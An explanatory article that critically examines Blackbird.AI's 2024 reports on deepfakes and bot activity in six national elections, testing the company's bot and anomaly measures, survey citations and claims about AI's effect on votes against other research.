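# Blackbird.AI's reports on AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 elections

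## Blackbird.AI, its measurements and its argument about AI

Blackbird.AI is a New York company that sells software and analysis for tracking harmful online stories about companies, people and institutions. During 2024 it published short reports on deepfakes (images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) and on bot activity around votes in Pakistan, Indonesia, India, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. The reports, which are public blog posts, mix the company's own measurements with news coverage and inference. Readers need some knowledge of what the company measures to tell the three apart.

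Wasim Khaled, the chief executive, and Naushad UzZaman founded Blackbird.AI. The company's fact page, *AI Information*, gives its launch year as 2017. It began in national security work and was expanding into the business market by 2021 (Khaled, interviewed in Mitra, 2021, *Thought Leaders in Artificial Intelligence*). Investors had put in $30 million by June 2023 (Bowden, 2023, *Blackbird.AI Secures $20M to Protect Businesses’ Reputations*) and a further $28 million by 2026 (Techstrong TV, 2026, *Wasim Khaled on Why Disinformation Has Become a Board-Level Risk*). The customers are mostly corporate security chiefs, public relations departments and government teams. A sales sheet for the company's language model, *RAV3N Risk LLM*, includes endorsements from the public relations firm Weber Shandwick and the US Army.

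These customers buy protection against "narrative attacks", the company's own term. Its *Glossary of Terms* defines a narrative as any assertion that shapes how people see a person, place or thing. A narrative becomes an attack when the tactics of misinformation and disinformation spread it and make it harmful. The assertion need not be false. The glossary also defines "malinformation" as the malicious sharing of facts, giving leaked company documents as the example.

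Blackbird.AI earns more when organisations believe that disinformation attacks are common, dangerous and hard to detect without help. Its articles usually end with an invitation to book a demonstration. This commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

### How a report is made

Blackbird.AI's main product is a platform called Constellation. Its public documentation describes a later version than the one used in 2024, but sales material from 2024 describes the same basic steps.

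According to the developers' guide, *Constellation*, an analyst sets up a project by choosing a data source and a search query. The software then collects the matching posts, and every percentage it produces describes this sample. If the analyst searches for a hashtag that bots are pushing, bots will make up a large part of the sample, and the analyst can infer little from the figure about the platform as a whole or about what voters saw.

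Next, a program sorts the posts into narratives and writes a title and summary for each. Constellation scores every narrative on five signals, which the company lists in *Narrative Details*: the volume of posts, the concentration of bot-like activity, the degree of anomalous activity, the likely reach (estimated from follower numbers) and the rate of growth. It also assigns accounts to "cohorts", or communities of like-minded users, such as supporters of a party or a foreign state. In addition to the five scores, there is an overall risk rating. *Blackbird.AI Launches Narrative Feed Powered by the RAV3N Risk LLM*, which announced the company's alert service, describes a risk score that draws on hundreds of signals and that customers can adjust to their own concerns, so two customers could see different scores for the same posts.

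Compass, a separate tool, checks a single claim against published sources. In a worked example in the developers' guide, *Constellation*, the narrative, drawn from 398 posts, is that Australia's expulsion of the Iranian ambassador was late but necessary. Compass labels it "Caution", on the grounds that there were credible security reasons for the expulsion but the claim's wording is partly subjective. A "Caution" label therefore doesn't mean that a claim is false. The example gives a headline, a label and a summary but doesn't list the sources consulted, so the verdict is hard for an outsider to retrace.

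Finally, people on the RAV3N team write the text. The team consists of intelligence analysts, data scientists, behavioural psychologists, linguists and national security professionals, according to MSSP Alert's *Blackbird AI Creates Narrative Intelligence and Research Team*. (The company also uses the name RAV3N for its language model and its annual report.) The team makes editorial decisions that the software's scores don't settle: what to search for, which narratives to feature and what they mean.

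### What "bot-like" and "anomalous" mean

Two measures recur in the company's reports, and it defines both of them in more than one way.

The glossary defines bot-like activity as activity "not coming from a human, programmed to do harm" and to speed up the spread of harmful narratives. According to *Post Analysis*, part of the user documentation, Constellation flags a post as bot-like when it comes from an account that behaves like a bot. The flag is a yes-or-no value attached to the account. Constellation can only infer from behaviour whether a human runs the account and whether that human means harm.

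The flag also doesn't show that AI wrote anything. A simple script that reposts a politician's speeches every ten minutes could trigger it, while a person who pastes chatbot-written posts into an ordinary account a few times a day might not. The 2024 sales sheet lists "generative AI" among the things the platform scores, but the later documentation includes no such measure among its five narrative signals or its risk flags for posts and accounts.

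Blackbird.AI defines anomalous activity more vaguely. Its glossary describes "inorganic behavior and manipulation" that amplifies or dampens a narrative, its user documentation refers to unusual patterns of amplification or behaviour, and its developers' guide, *Constellation*, has only a "Behavioral Manipulation score" from a model called BBMI. An unusual pattern of spread may well come from coordination, but it may also come from breaking news or from a fan community reacting at once to the same photograph. The company's article *Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce Vs. The Internet* reports 28.2% anomalous and 14.3% bot-like activity in one dataset. If both figures are shares of the same posts, at least 49% of the anomalous posts, and possibly all of them, came from accounts that the software did not classify as bots.

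The documentation is more careful about bot labels than the glossary. *Actor Intelligence*, the guide to a paid add-on for studying individual accounts, advises analysts not to rely solely on the bot label and to read the accompanying written explanation. The add-on includes the newest bot classifier and works only for accounts on X. Elsewhere, the company uses an older classifier. *Author Analysis* notes that some accounts have no bot flag.

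The reports include no number that an outsider could use to judge the results. *Narrative List* defines a narrative's bot percentage as the share of its posts that meet a "bot-like threshold", but doesn't give a value for the threshold. Another version of *Narrative List* describes a similar measure, "Bot-Like Post Density", as a percentage of authors. The two percentages can differ widely. Suppose the software flags ten of the 100 accounts in a conversation as bots. If those ten write 30 posts each and the other 90 write five each, bots are 10% of the authors but write 40% of the posts.

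The documentation also gives no error rates, and these matter most when real bots are scarce. Let *s* be the true share of bots among the accounts, *t* the fraction of bots that a classifier catches and *f* the fraction of humans that it flags by mistake. The share that it reports is then

*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

If 5% of accounts were bots, a classifier that caught 80% of bots and wrongly flagged 10% of people would report 13.5% of accounts as bots, and about seven in ten of those accounts would belong to humans. These error rates are invented because Blackbird.AI publishes none, and its classifiers may be much better. But a reader who sees "14% bot-like" can't tell whether they are, and needs at least a comparison with an ordinary conversation to interpret the number.

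### The argument that AI changes the threat

Blackbird.AI argues that AI makes influence campaigns cheaper, faster and more believable. Khaled made the point about cost in a *Webinar* on the company's 2026 report, and a product announcement from the same year, *Blackbird.AI Launches RAV3N Recon and Constellation API*, says that AI tools have "collapsed the cost" of creating and amplifying harmful campaigns. Campaigns are faster because a machine can write, test and rewrite a message without waiting for a human. They are more believable because AI can produce realistic fake video and audio, and text that suits its audience.

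*Welcome To Thoughtnet*, by Blackbird.AI senior intelligence analyst Rennie Westcott, is the company's fullest account of how this would work. Westcott uses "Thoughtnet" for a network of automated accounts that pose as people with personas suited to a target audience, are embedded in that audience's online networks, are directed by one entity, and gather quickly around posts that express a chosen narrative. The operator lets the accounts settle into a community and watches the conversation. At a good moment, the accounts push a story together so that it seems to have grassroots support. Real members then pass it on, and it looks like their own opinion. Westcott calls this "narrative laundering".

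Westcott observes that fake accounts cost almost nothing to make but are hard to make convincing. Crude bots are recognizable because they post too much, share similar usernames or write nonsense. A language model can remove at least the last of these signs. But the four-part definition doesn't require AI, and people have run fake personas by hand for years.

Westcott provides less evidence for the mechanism than explanation of it. In data on conversation about the war in Ukraine, users whom Constellation had classed as pro-Russian were 60.7% more likely to be bots than users in general, and 18% more likely to take part in coordinated campaigns, as judged by the anomalous measure. Westcott doesn't give the sample size, the dates of the data, the names of any networks or the base rate of bots. If the software flagged 10% of all users as bots, it would flag about 16% of the pro-Russian group,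 and if it flagged 2%, about 3%. In either case, most of the pro-Russian accounts would not be flagged.

Some of the gap might also come from people misclassified as bots. The newer classifier, at least, considers posting patterns and content, so it might flag committed partisans who repost the same material all day. Even if every flag were right, a higher rate of bots in one political camp wouldn't show that a single entity controlled them or that AI wrote their posts. Westcott concedes that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions about who runs such accounts. The article therefore describes a type of network and gives a statistic compatible with it, but doesn't document a case. Cases do exist, such as the AI-run network of at least 686 accounts described in Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs*.

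*Deepfakes, Bots, and Manipulated Media*, Blackbird.AI's review of the year, made stronger claims. It asserts that bots powered by generative AI "executed large-scale campaigns" in 2024 and adapted in real time, and that Thoughtnets have already shown they can influence elections. It names no such bot network, and the Westcott article it is summarising at that point contains no evidence about any election.

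The review's fifteen top cases fit oddly with its introduction, which is about AI. They include conspiracy theories about an earthquake near New York, false stories about hurricane relief, rumours about Korean pop singers, and the GameStop affair of 2021, in which real investors on an online forum bought the company's stock. None of the fifteen is devoted to an election, although Blackbird.AI had reported on six elections that year. Only three entries attribute anything to attackers' use of AI: one about deepfakes of Taylor Swift, one about a security conference, and the Thoughtnet article.

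Some other entries do identify an actor. The French agency Viginum had uncovered a campaign by state-affiliated actors against the Paris Olympics, and Blackbird.AI's own software found copies of Russian state media sites at new addresses, which let the outlets get around sanctions. The second finding looks solid and useful, but it concerns copied websites, and AI isn't needed to explain it.

The review also relies on the World Economic Forum. It claims that narrative attacks "became the number one global threat" in 2024, as the Forum had forecast that January. It later describes the Forum's top risk as "manipulated narratives", and then as "AI-enabled narrative attacks" in the short term. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* actually ranked misinformation and disinformation first for the short term, based on a survey of experts. Blackbird.AI has replaced the Forum's term with a wider one,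 since a narrative attack can consist of true claims. More importantly, the ranking records what experts feared before 2024 had properly begun, so it can't confirm what happened that year. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a Brussels research group, notes that the Forum ranked the same risk first again in its 2025 report. By 2026 it had slipped to second, as Blackbird.AI acknowledges in its summary of its own annual report.

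That annual report, *The RAV3N Report*, came out in February 2026. Its headline findings come from a survey of security and business leaders, in which 58% of organisations had experienced a narrative attack and 18% felt confident that they could detect one. The summary doesn't include the number of respondents or how the company found them, yet it generalises the 58% to "more than half of global organizations". Its second-hand figures also need care. It cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that businesses will soon spend over $500 billion on countering narrative attacks, while the company's product announcement puts Gartner's forecast at $30 billion by 2028.

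Blackbird.AI's central example on AI is a hacking case from September 2025, when Anthropic, the AI company, detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used an AI system to carry out most steps of an attempted breach with little human involvement. Blackbird.AI reasons that the same abilities "can be applied" to propaganda, with AI agents writing messages and testing which ones catch on. This is a reasonable inference from one kind of operation to another, but the summary names no influence network that worked this way. Another passage nevertheless states the possibility as fact, saying that the same abilities already "power" narrative manipulation on an unprecedented scale.

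The summary also gives little evidence for the claim about cost. The only price it lists for anything an attacker might buy is a few hundred dollars, for a kit that builds ransomware. AI has very likely made persuasive text and images cheaper to produce. But the company also argues in the same summary that the risk no longer lies in individual posts or videos, and that networks of accounts and communities determine what spreads. If so, cheap content is of little use to an attacker without an audience, and the company's argument depends on AI being able to build one.

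## Reports on the votes in Pakistan, Indonesia, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom

Emily Kohlman, an intelligence analyst at Blackbird.AI with a background in journalism, wrote the company's reports on five national elections between February and July 2024. A typical report retells news coverage and adds one or two charts from Constellation and some Compass checks of viral claims. Most of the deepfakes described are real and well documented, but the company's own data rarely bear on AI.

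### Pakistan

Pakistan voted on 8 February with the former prime minister Imran Khan in prison and his party, Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), unable to use its cricket-bat symbol on the ballot. The night before, videos spread in which Khan and another PTI politician appeared to tell supporters to boycott the vote. Kohlman's account of the videos, in *How AI-Generated Speeches And Deep Fakes Shaped The 2024 General Election*, relies on a France 24 programme about fakes and a Compass check that relayed Khan's denial. Ong (2024), in *Deepfakes in an election year*, also reported a fake Khan announcing a boycott, so there is little doubt that such a video existed. Kohlman gives no view counts and no evidence that the videos kept anyone from voting.

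Khan's own campaign openly used AI too. Khan used it to hold online rallies from prison, and on 9 February his YouTube page carried a victory speech that AI had generated from notes he had passed to his lawyers. His official account labelled it "AI version". Pakistani voters therefore had to know whether Khan had authorised a video, not just whether it was artificial. Some PTI supporters sensibly advised avoiding any video that hadn't come from the party's official accounts.

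According to the report's title, AI speeches and deepfakes "shaped" the election. But the only speech Kohlman describes in any detail came out the day after the vote. The earlier online rallies could have won votes, though she doesn't estimate how many.

In Pakistan, Constellation measured a jump in posts about phone and internet outages on election day, and a rise in talk about "Form 45", the official record of a polling station's count. A network graph connects PTI's accounts with the users discussing the form and marks anomalous behaviour in red. The outages were real, and PTI had publicly asked its voters to wait outside polling stations for the forms, so genuine supporters had good reason to post about them at the same time. None of these measurements concerns AI, but Kohlman ends by calling the use of deepfakes "pervasive".

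### Indonesia

Indonesia voted six days later. Kohlman writes that deepfakes and "softfakes" had a growing influence on public opinion in that election. A softfake is AI-generated media that flatters a candidate, usually made by the candidate's own side. Rumman Chowdhury, then the US science envoy for AI, warned about softfakes in early 2024 and urged people to resist finding them "funny" or "cute", according to Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand*.

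The best-known example is the campaign of the winner, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of human rights abuses. AI helped turn him into a "cuddly grandpa", in the words of CFR's *AI in Context*, despite AI companies' rules against electoral uses. His campaign also ran a website where supporters could generate pictures of themselves with the candidates in exchange for personal information, according to Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A chubby-cheeked cartoon can influence voters who know it isn't a photograph. Its effect is especially hard to measure because asking people whether they believed it doesn't show whether it influenced them.

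Indonesia has unusually good evidence on whether people believe ordinary deepfakes. The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, and an Indonesian pollster interviewed 2,020 randomly sampled eligible voters across 34 provinces face to face in each of two waves. One fake the interviewers presented was a video of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would have impressed Muslim voters. Fulcrum reports that 19% had seen it before and 28% believed that the speech had happened. Another was a recording of a party chairman, Surya Paloh, scolding the rival candidate Anies Baswedan, which 23% had heard before and 18% believed.

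In the sample, 28% believed the Arabic speech but only 19% had seen it before, so at least 9% believed a video they first saw in the interview. The belief figures are therefore better evidence of how convincing the fakes were than of how many voters they misled during the campaign.

*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports that belief also followed party preference. People who leaned towards Anies, for example, were less likely to believe the recording that embarrassed him. People were also more likely to come across fakes that suited their side, which makes any effect on votes harder to measure. If Prabowo's supporters were more likely to see a flattering fake, a link between seeing it and voting for him wouldn't show that the fake had won him votes. The researchers call the effect on votes uncertain.

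A third fake was a video of Suharto, the dead dictator who had founded the Golkar party, urging people to vote for its candidates. A Golkar politician posted it, and BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* covered the resulting row. The video had 4.7 million views on X alone, according to Ong. The politician probably wasn't trying to convince anyone that Suharto was alive, but 14.5% of the survey's respondents thought the speech was authentic.

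### India

The report on India contains the most striking statistics of the series. In Kohlman, in *Indian Voters Inundated with Deepfakes During the Largest Democratic Exercise*, more than 75% of Indians saw political deepfakes in the general election and nearly one in four believed that AI-generated content was real. Both figures match a survey by McAfee, a security company that was itself promoting a deepfake detector. Digital Terminal's *McAfee Research Reveals 1 in 4 Indians Encounter Political Deepfakes* reprints McAfee's findings, and Firstpost's *Over 75% of Indians exposed to deepfake videos* (2024) is one of the press reports on them. The wording changes along the way:

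| Source | The 75% | The "nearly one in four" |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Terminal | Had seen deepfake content of any kind in the past 12 months | 22% had recently met a political deepfake that they later discovered to be fake |
| Firstpost | Had seen deepfake videos in the past 12 months | 22% had met a political deepfake that they initially believed |
| Kohlman | Saw political deepfakes in the general election | Believed AI-generated content was real |

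The first claim is wrong in two ways. McAfee's 75% covers all kinds of deepfakes, including fake celebrities and scams. The fieldwork also took place in January and February 2024, before voting, which ran from 19 April to 1 June, so the survey couldn't have measured what Indians saw in the election. Kohlman's other figures were also a reason to doubt the claim. She puts the electorate at nearly a billion and India's social media users at over 460 million. Three quarters of the electorate would be about 750 million people, so nearly 300 million voters would have had to see political deepfakes somewhere other than social media.

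The second claim describes people who had found out about a fake as people who had believed it. McAfee reported belief separately, and only for respondents who had encountered or fallen for a deepfake scam. Of those, 22% (coincidentally the same figure) had seen a clip of a political candidate and thought it was real at first. In the whole sample, 38% had encountered a deepfake scam and 18% had been victims of one. The people briefly fooled by a candidate clip therefore make up about 8% of the sample if the victims are part of the 38%, or about 12% if the two groups don't overlap.

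A survey like this can't count people who never discovered that a clip was fake, so the true share of people fooled could be higher than any of these numbers. But the sample was just over 1,000 Indian "consumers", according to TMCnet's *McAfee Study Reveals Peoples' Deep Concerns About the Impact of AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2024), and McAfee doesn't explain in its description how the polling firm chose them. The same survey found that 23% of Americans had recently come across a political deepfake, slightly more than in India. The survey is therefore poor evidence that Indian voters in particular were "inundated". According to an editorial note on Kohlman's report, Compass checked every link in it, but the errors remained.

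The evidence for individual cases is stronger. Parties cloned politicians' voices to telephone voters and to reach them in languages the politicians don't speak. The DMK, a party in southern India, used AI to recreate its leader Muthuvel Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018, to campaign for his son. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, also found that AI helped parties to work across 22 official languages, and that they used it for fake audio and parodies. Of these uses, translation probably mattered most to ordinary campaigning, and it needn't deceive anyone if voters know the candidate isn't really speaking Tamil or Bengali.

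Other cases were plainly deceptive or hostile. Fake videos showed the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and kept spreading after both men complained to the police. Another fake mocked the Muslim politician Asaduddin Owaisi by showing him singing Hindu devotional songs. Kohlman mixes these with material that doesn't depend on AI, such as the holograms of Modi at rallies in 2014 and a campaign video in which a weeping woman credits him with stopping the war in Ukraine.

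Kohlman says that Constellation analysed "millions" of social media conversations and uncovered "the influence of deepfakes". But the only result from social media data that she then describes is anger at a real campaign speech in which Modi called Muslims "infiltrators".

### Mexico

In January 2024 a video appeared in which Claudia Sheinbaum, the front-runner for the Mexican presidency, seemed to invite people to make a small investment for a large return. Kohlman, in *Deepfakes, Identity Politics, and Misinformation Campaigns Target the Mexican Election*, infers that the goal was "likely to undermine" Sheinbaum's chances of becoming president. Kohlman gives no evidence for this motive, and a simpler motive would be to defraud viewers.

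The scammers behind the video asked viewers for 4,000 pesos, according to OECD's *Claudia Sheinbaum warns of AI deepfake video used in investment scam* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Fraudsters need a face that people trust, and the most popular candidate in the country is an obvious choice. That April, a similar scam used deepfakes of the outgoing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, to sell fake investments in the state oil company, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Mexican President Used in Pemex Investment Scam* (2024). Kohlman notes that Mexican presidents serve only one term, so nobody made that video to prevent his re-election. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has attributed deepfake fraud campaigns in Mexico and eight other countries to a single criminal group, according to Riviera Maya News' *Cybercriminals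 target Mexico with deepfake attacks using public figures*.

None of this proves who made the Sheinbaum video. A scam could also have hurt her if its victims blamed her for their losses, but that wouldn't show that its makers intended to harm her, and the evidence favours a financial motive. Kohlman's description of the video closely matches Mexico News Daily's *Video circulating of Claudia Sheinbaum is apparently a ‘deepfake’*, including Sheinbaum's phrase "complete fraud", and Kohlman cites no Constellation data on who spread it. Kohlman's other example is better evidence of political sabotage. A week before the vote, an account posing as a news outlet shared AI-generated audio in which Sheinbaum seemed to admit that her campaign was failing in a key state.

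Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections*, looked at the whole campaign and found much less to worry about. The two work at the Eon Institute, a Mexican think tank, and drew on 13 experts and a media search by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations. From the 5,934 items the search returned, they identified 44 distinct cases of AI in the election. (DGAP's summary page, *Mexico*, gives 48.) They call malicious use "surprisingly minimal", and DGAP calls AI use "modest". Many supposed deepfakes were cheap fakes, made with simple editing tools.

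The 5,934 results came from a search for AI stories and included duplicates and articles unrelated to the Mexican election, so dividing 44 by 5,934 does not give the share of election news that concerned AI. The search could also find only what journalists had noticed, and might have missed a fake recording shared in a few village chat groups. Still, a systematic search gives a far better idea of the scale than a handful of famous examples.

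Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo classify the Sheinbaum video as fraud and cybercrime, along with four similar cases. They also include it in a list of the five most covered "malicious" electoral uses, but that list contains an AI spokesperson that Sheinbaum's rival Xóchitl Gálvez had openly presented as her own, so the heading doesn't reliably describe the items on the list.

The study also covers two problems that are missing from Kohlman's report. In at least two cases, politicians seem to have dismissed genuine material as AI-generated, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend". In at least two others, someone used AI to make and distribute sexual images of female candidates. These images are some of the clearest cases of harm from AI in the election, whether or not they changed any votes. Their omission is surprising because Kohlman has a whole section on misogynistic attacks in the campaign.

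Constellation's graph for Mexico shows allegations that the governing party, Morena, was corrupt, shaded by how angry they were. It doesn't measure AI content, and angry accusations of corruption are normal in an election. Kohlman concludes that deepfakes and criminal groups, which were murdering candidates, "both worked to influence the outcome". Sheinbaum won with 59.4% of the vote against 27.9% for Gálvez, and the Eon Institute's experts thought that such a predictable result had given the parties little reason to invest in AI.

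### United Kingdom

*Narrative Attacks Work to Influence Voters Ahead of the UK General Election* came out before the vote on 4 July, so it could only describe attempts at influence. Kohlman used Constellation to analyse over a million social media conversations. Her leading examples of AI are older than the campaign, as Rishi Sunak called the election in May. One is an audio clip from October 2023 in which the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, seemed to abuse his staff. Another, which Kohlman dates to February 2024, is a clip in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to disparage Armistice Day and put pro-Palestinian marches first, though Khan wasn't standing in the general election.

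Some of the more recent material wasn't deceptive. A presenter for the channel GB News posted AI-generated pictures of Starmer that played on themes of gay pride and cultural diversity. They may have been unpleasant, but they were caricatures, which don't depend on being mistaken for photographs. Although the report is about narrative attacks, Kohlman also devotes a section to "AI Steve", a chatbot and avatar through which the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton. Endacott planned to take the seat himself if he won. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, lists AI Steve among the ways AI might improve democracy, because it collected voters' questions and helped turn them into policy proposals.

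The most serious allegation is Kohlman's claim that "inauthentic, bot-like amplification" helped hashtags such as #VoteReform and #LabourLosing, which supported Nigel Farage's Reform UK and attacked Labour. She cites repetitive posting and accounts without personal identifiers as signs of this, and includes a network graph in which deeper red means more bot-like activity. She doesn't give a count of accounts, a percentage or a comparison with the supporters of other parties.

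Kohlman then raises the possibility of foreign interference, citing pro-Kremlin accounts that were active before the European elections in June. She doesn't connect those accounts to the Reform UK hashtags, name anyone who ran the British accounts, or offer evidence that AI wrote their posts. The report's introduction nevertheless describes the bot-like activity as "a network of bots".

Stockwell gives her some support. He found that domestic users had promoted their preferred parties through fake bot accounts, and that networks linked to the Russian state had spread xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook. But these were separate activities, and the bot accounts he describes were British. He also describes a false rumour that a Reform UK candidate didn't exist, which spread because the candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited. The candidate received online abuse.

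Stockwell's institute also tried to count viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes. It found 16 confirmed cases during the British campaign and 11 in the European and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. The 16 cases can't be expressed as a proportion of Blackbird.AI's million conversations, since a single case may involve thousands of posts. The count also leaves out anything that didn't go viral or that nobody could confirm as AI. Unlike Blackbird.AI's much larger dataset, though, it gives a figure specifically for AI-generated disinformation.

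### Audiences and votes

The AI content in these elections consisted of identifiable items, such as a video of Khan, a recording of Sheinbaum and a chatbot in Brighton. Kohlman's reports on Pakistan, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom don't document a network of AI-run personas like the one in Westcott's "Thoughtnet" article. When it's clear who published an item, it was often someone who already had an audience, such as Khan's party, the Golkar politician or the GB News presenter.

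*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make AI-generated propaganda and people who defend against it, identifies efficiency as the main risk, because AI helps produce content that is harder to detect and works in more languages and formats. This fits Blackbird.AI's argument about cost and speed better than most of Kohlman's examples do. Indian parties, for example, used voice clones in different languages, much of it openly. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) also singles out Pakistan, Indonesia and India for heavier use of AI, including in candidates' own messages, but finds that AI disinformation was rarer and less effective than most people had expected.

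Kohlman often writes that deepfakes "worked to influence" an election. The phrase literally describes what their makers wanted, but readers could easily take it to mean that the deepfakes succeeded. To establish an effect on votes, a researcher would have to know who saw a fake before voting, and how similar people who hadn't seen it voted. Constellation collects posts, which don't show how anyone voted. Stockwell found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully changed a result in the 2024 elections. He says this was because there was little of this material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often agreed with it already.

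## The US election report and its use by the press

On 10 September 2024, after the televised debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, the singer Taylor Swift endorsed Harris on Instagram. Blackbird.AI's report on the American race, Terry and Pollick's *Taylor Swift Targeted by AI-Fueled Deepfakes and Narrative Attacks*, analyses posts about Swift. It sorts the reaction to the endorsement into twelve narratives and also examines a month of conversation about her. It contains more figures than any of Kohlman's five reports.

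Left-leaning accounts celebrated Swift's endorsement of Harris, hoping it would bring out young voters. Supporters and detractors fought over the hashtag #CatLadiesForKamala, since Swift had signed off as a "childless cat lady", a reference to an old remark by Trump's running mate, JD Vance. Conservatives complained about celebrities in politics, called Swift a billionaire whom Harris's policies wouldn't affect, and dismissed women who supported Harris as childish. A few accounts wanted to take the vote away from women. Others claimed that Swift had turned off comments to escape a backlash, that she had backed Harris only because Brittany Mahomes, the wife of an American football star, backed Trump, or that supporting Harris made her a communist. Some joked that Haitian migrants might get her cat, a reference to a false rumour about Springfield, Ohio. Critics asked why she had endorsed Harris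 but not spoken about Palestine. The remaining narrative was a real remark by Trump, who had told a reporter that Swift would "probably pay a price" in the marketplace.

Most of this is opinion, and some of it is ugly, but Terry and Pollick correct the claim about comments. Swift had kept comments turned off for some time.

### The fake endorsement images

The report mentions AI-generated election images twice. Before Swift's endorsement, fake pictures showed her and her fans backing Trump. Afterwards, others showed her in a red cloak with the Soviet hammer and sickle. The report doesn't mention that Trump had shared fake endorsement images, which was the main reason they became news.

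Trump posted a set of pictures on 18 August on Truth Social, his own social network, where he had 7.6 million followers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump posted a fake Taylor Swift image*. One showed Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told the newspaper that the set seemed to mix real and fake ones, which he called "devious".

*Fake it off* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, gives the best account of where the images came from. Trump posted screenshots from two X accounts, @amuse and @akafacehots, which had posted the images the day before. The @amuse account, whose profile advertises conservative headlines with a dash of satire and AI, had labelled its post as satire. The post claimed that Swift's fans wanted a strong leader after a suspected terrorist plot forced her to cancel concerts in Vienna.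 Terry and Pollick describe the same claim, but attribute it to "influential hyper-partisan-leaning accounts" and don't mention satire.

Posts by @amuse had 1.2 million views by mid-September. Other users replied with their own AI pictures of Swift and Trump, most of which got far fewer views, often just hundreds. Anyone could make such a picture, but few people saw it unless someone with a large following shared it.

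The fakes may also have backfired. Swift wrote in her endorsement that they had "conjured up my fears around AI" and led her to conclude that she should be open about how she planned to vote. DFRLab reports that more than 406,000 people visited the government's voter registration site within 24 hours of her post. That figure doesn't show how many of them registered, and some might have visited anyway because the debate had only just ended. Still, Swift's explanation is better evidence of a political effect than anything in Terry and Pollick's report, whose text omits it.

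At a conference earlier that year, Khaled (*Brainstorm Tech 2024*, 2024) argued that companies need to know how far a piece of content has spread and how it affects the public, not just whether it is AI-generated. This is a sensible standard, but Terry and Pollick give no view counts for either set of election images.

### What the percentages can show

Over the month studied, election narratives had the highest share of bot-like posts, at roughly 14–15%. Between 55.2% and 67.8% of their posts showed anomalous activity, the company's measure of unusual patterns of spread. Terry and Pollick infer that political narratives about Swift were "the most likely to show signs of targeted coordination and manipulation".

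The anomalous scores don't support this. The three highest scores that month were for fan chatter about Swift's outings with her boyfriend, the footballer Travis Kelce, about surprise songs and guests at her London concerts, and about record attendance. Terry and Pollick reasonably explain these as the work of a devoted community that keeps returning to the same topics. Of the twelve narratives after the endorsement, #CatLadiesForKamala scored highest, which they attribute to its being a hashtag campaign. But if enthusiasm can produce the highest scores in the dataset, it can also produce somewhat lower ones among people who feel strongly about an election.

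Terry and Pollick attribute the chatter about Kelce to fans, but the report's closing advice doesn't account for this explanation. It describes anomalous activity around both Swift's politics and her "personal life", which would include the chatter about Kelce, as a sign of rapidly spreading misinformation, often coordinated by bad actors.

News could also explain a burst of posts without coordination. DFRLab counted posts that mentioned both Trump and Swift from mid-August to mid-September and found three peaks, which coincided with Trump's fake images, Swift's endorsement and a post in which Trump wrote "I HATE TAYLOR SWIFT!" To show coordination, Terry and Pollick would need more specific evidence, such as accounts that posted identical text within seconds of each other or that shared an operator.

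The bot-like figures are harder to dismiss. After the endorsement, the communism narrative had the highest bot-like share, at 27.6% of users. The Mahomes theory had 25.8%, with no unit given, and the complaint about Palestine had 23.1% of users. These figures can't be compared directly with the monthly 14–15%, which is a share of posts.

To estimate how many real bots they imply, a reader can turn round the formula from the first section. With *r* for the flagged share, *t* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the true share is

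*s* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a detector flags 80% of bots and 10% of non-bots, a flagged share of 14.5% means that (14.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 6.4%, are bots. All the error rates in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed detection and false-positive rates | 14.5% flagged | 23.1% flagged | 25.8% flagged | 27.6% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 5% | 12.7% | 24.1% | 27.7% | 30.1% |
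| 80% and 10% | 6.4% | 18.7% | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| 80% and 14.5% | 0% | 13.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 89% and 15% | 0% | 10.9% | 14.6% | 17.0% |

(In the last row, the formula gives slightly less than zero for 14.5%, which means that false positives alone would more than account for the flags.)

The monthly figure is therefore compatible with anything from no bots to a substantial number, but the figures for the three narratives imply some real bots in each. If the classifier is about as accurate as assumed here, Terry and Pollick's claim of inauthentic amplification in the communism narrative is plausible. Even then, the figure wouldn't show whether the bots spread the hammer-and-sickle pictures.

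The last row uses the error rates of a real classifier. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) built a bot detector for Twitter (now X) and tested it on accounts that volunteers had labelled. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of such studies, quotes 15% false positives and 11% false negatives for this detector, so it caught 89% of bots. Blackbird.AI's classifier is newer and may do better, but these rates come from academics who published their method, so they aren't an unfairly low standard.

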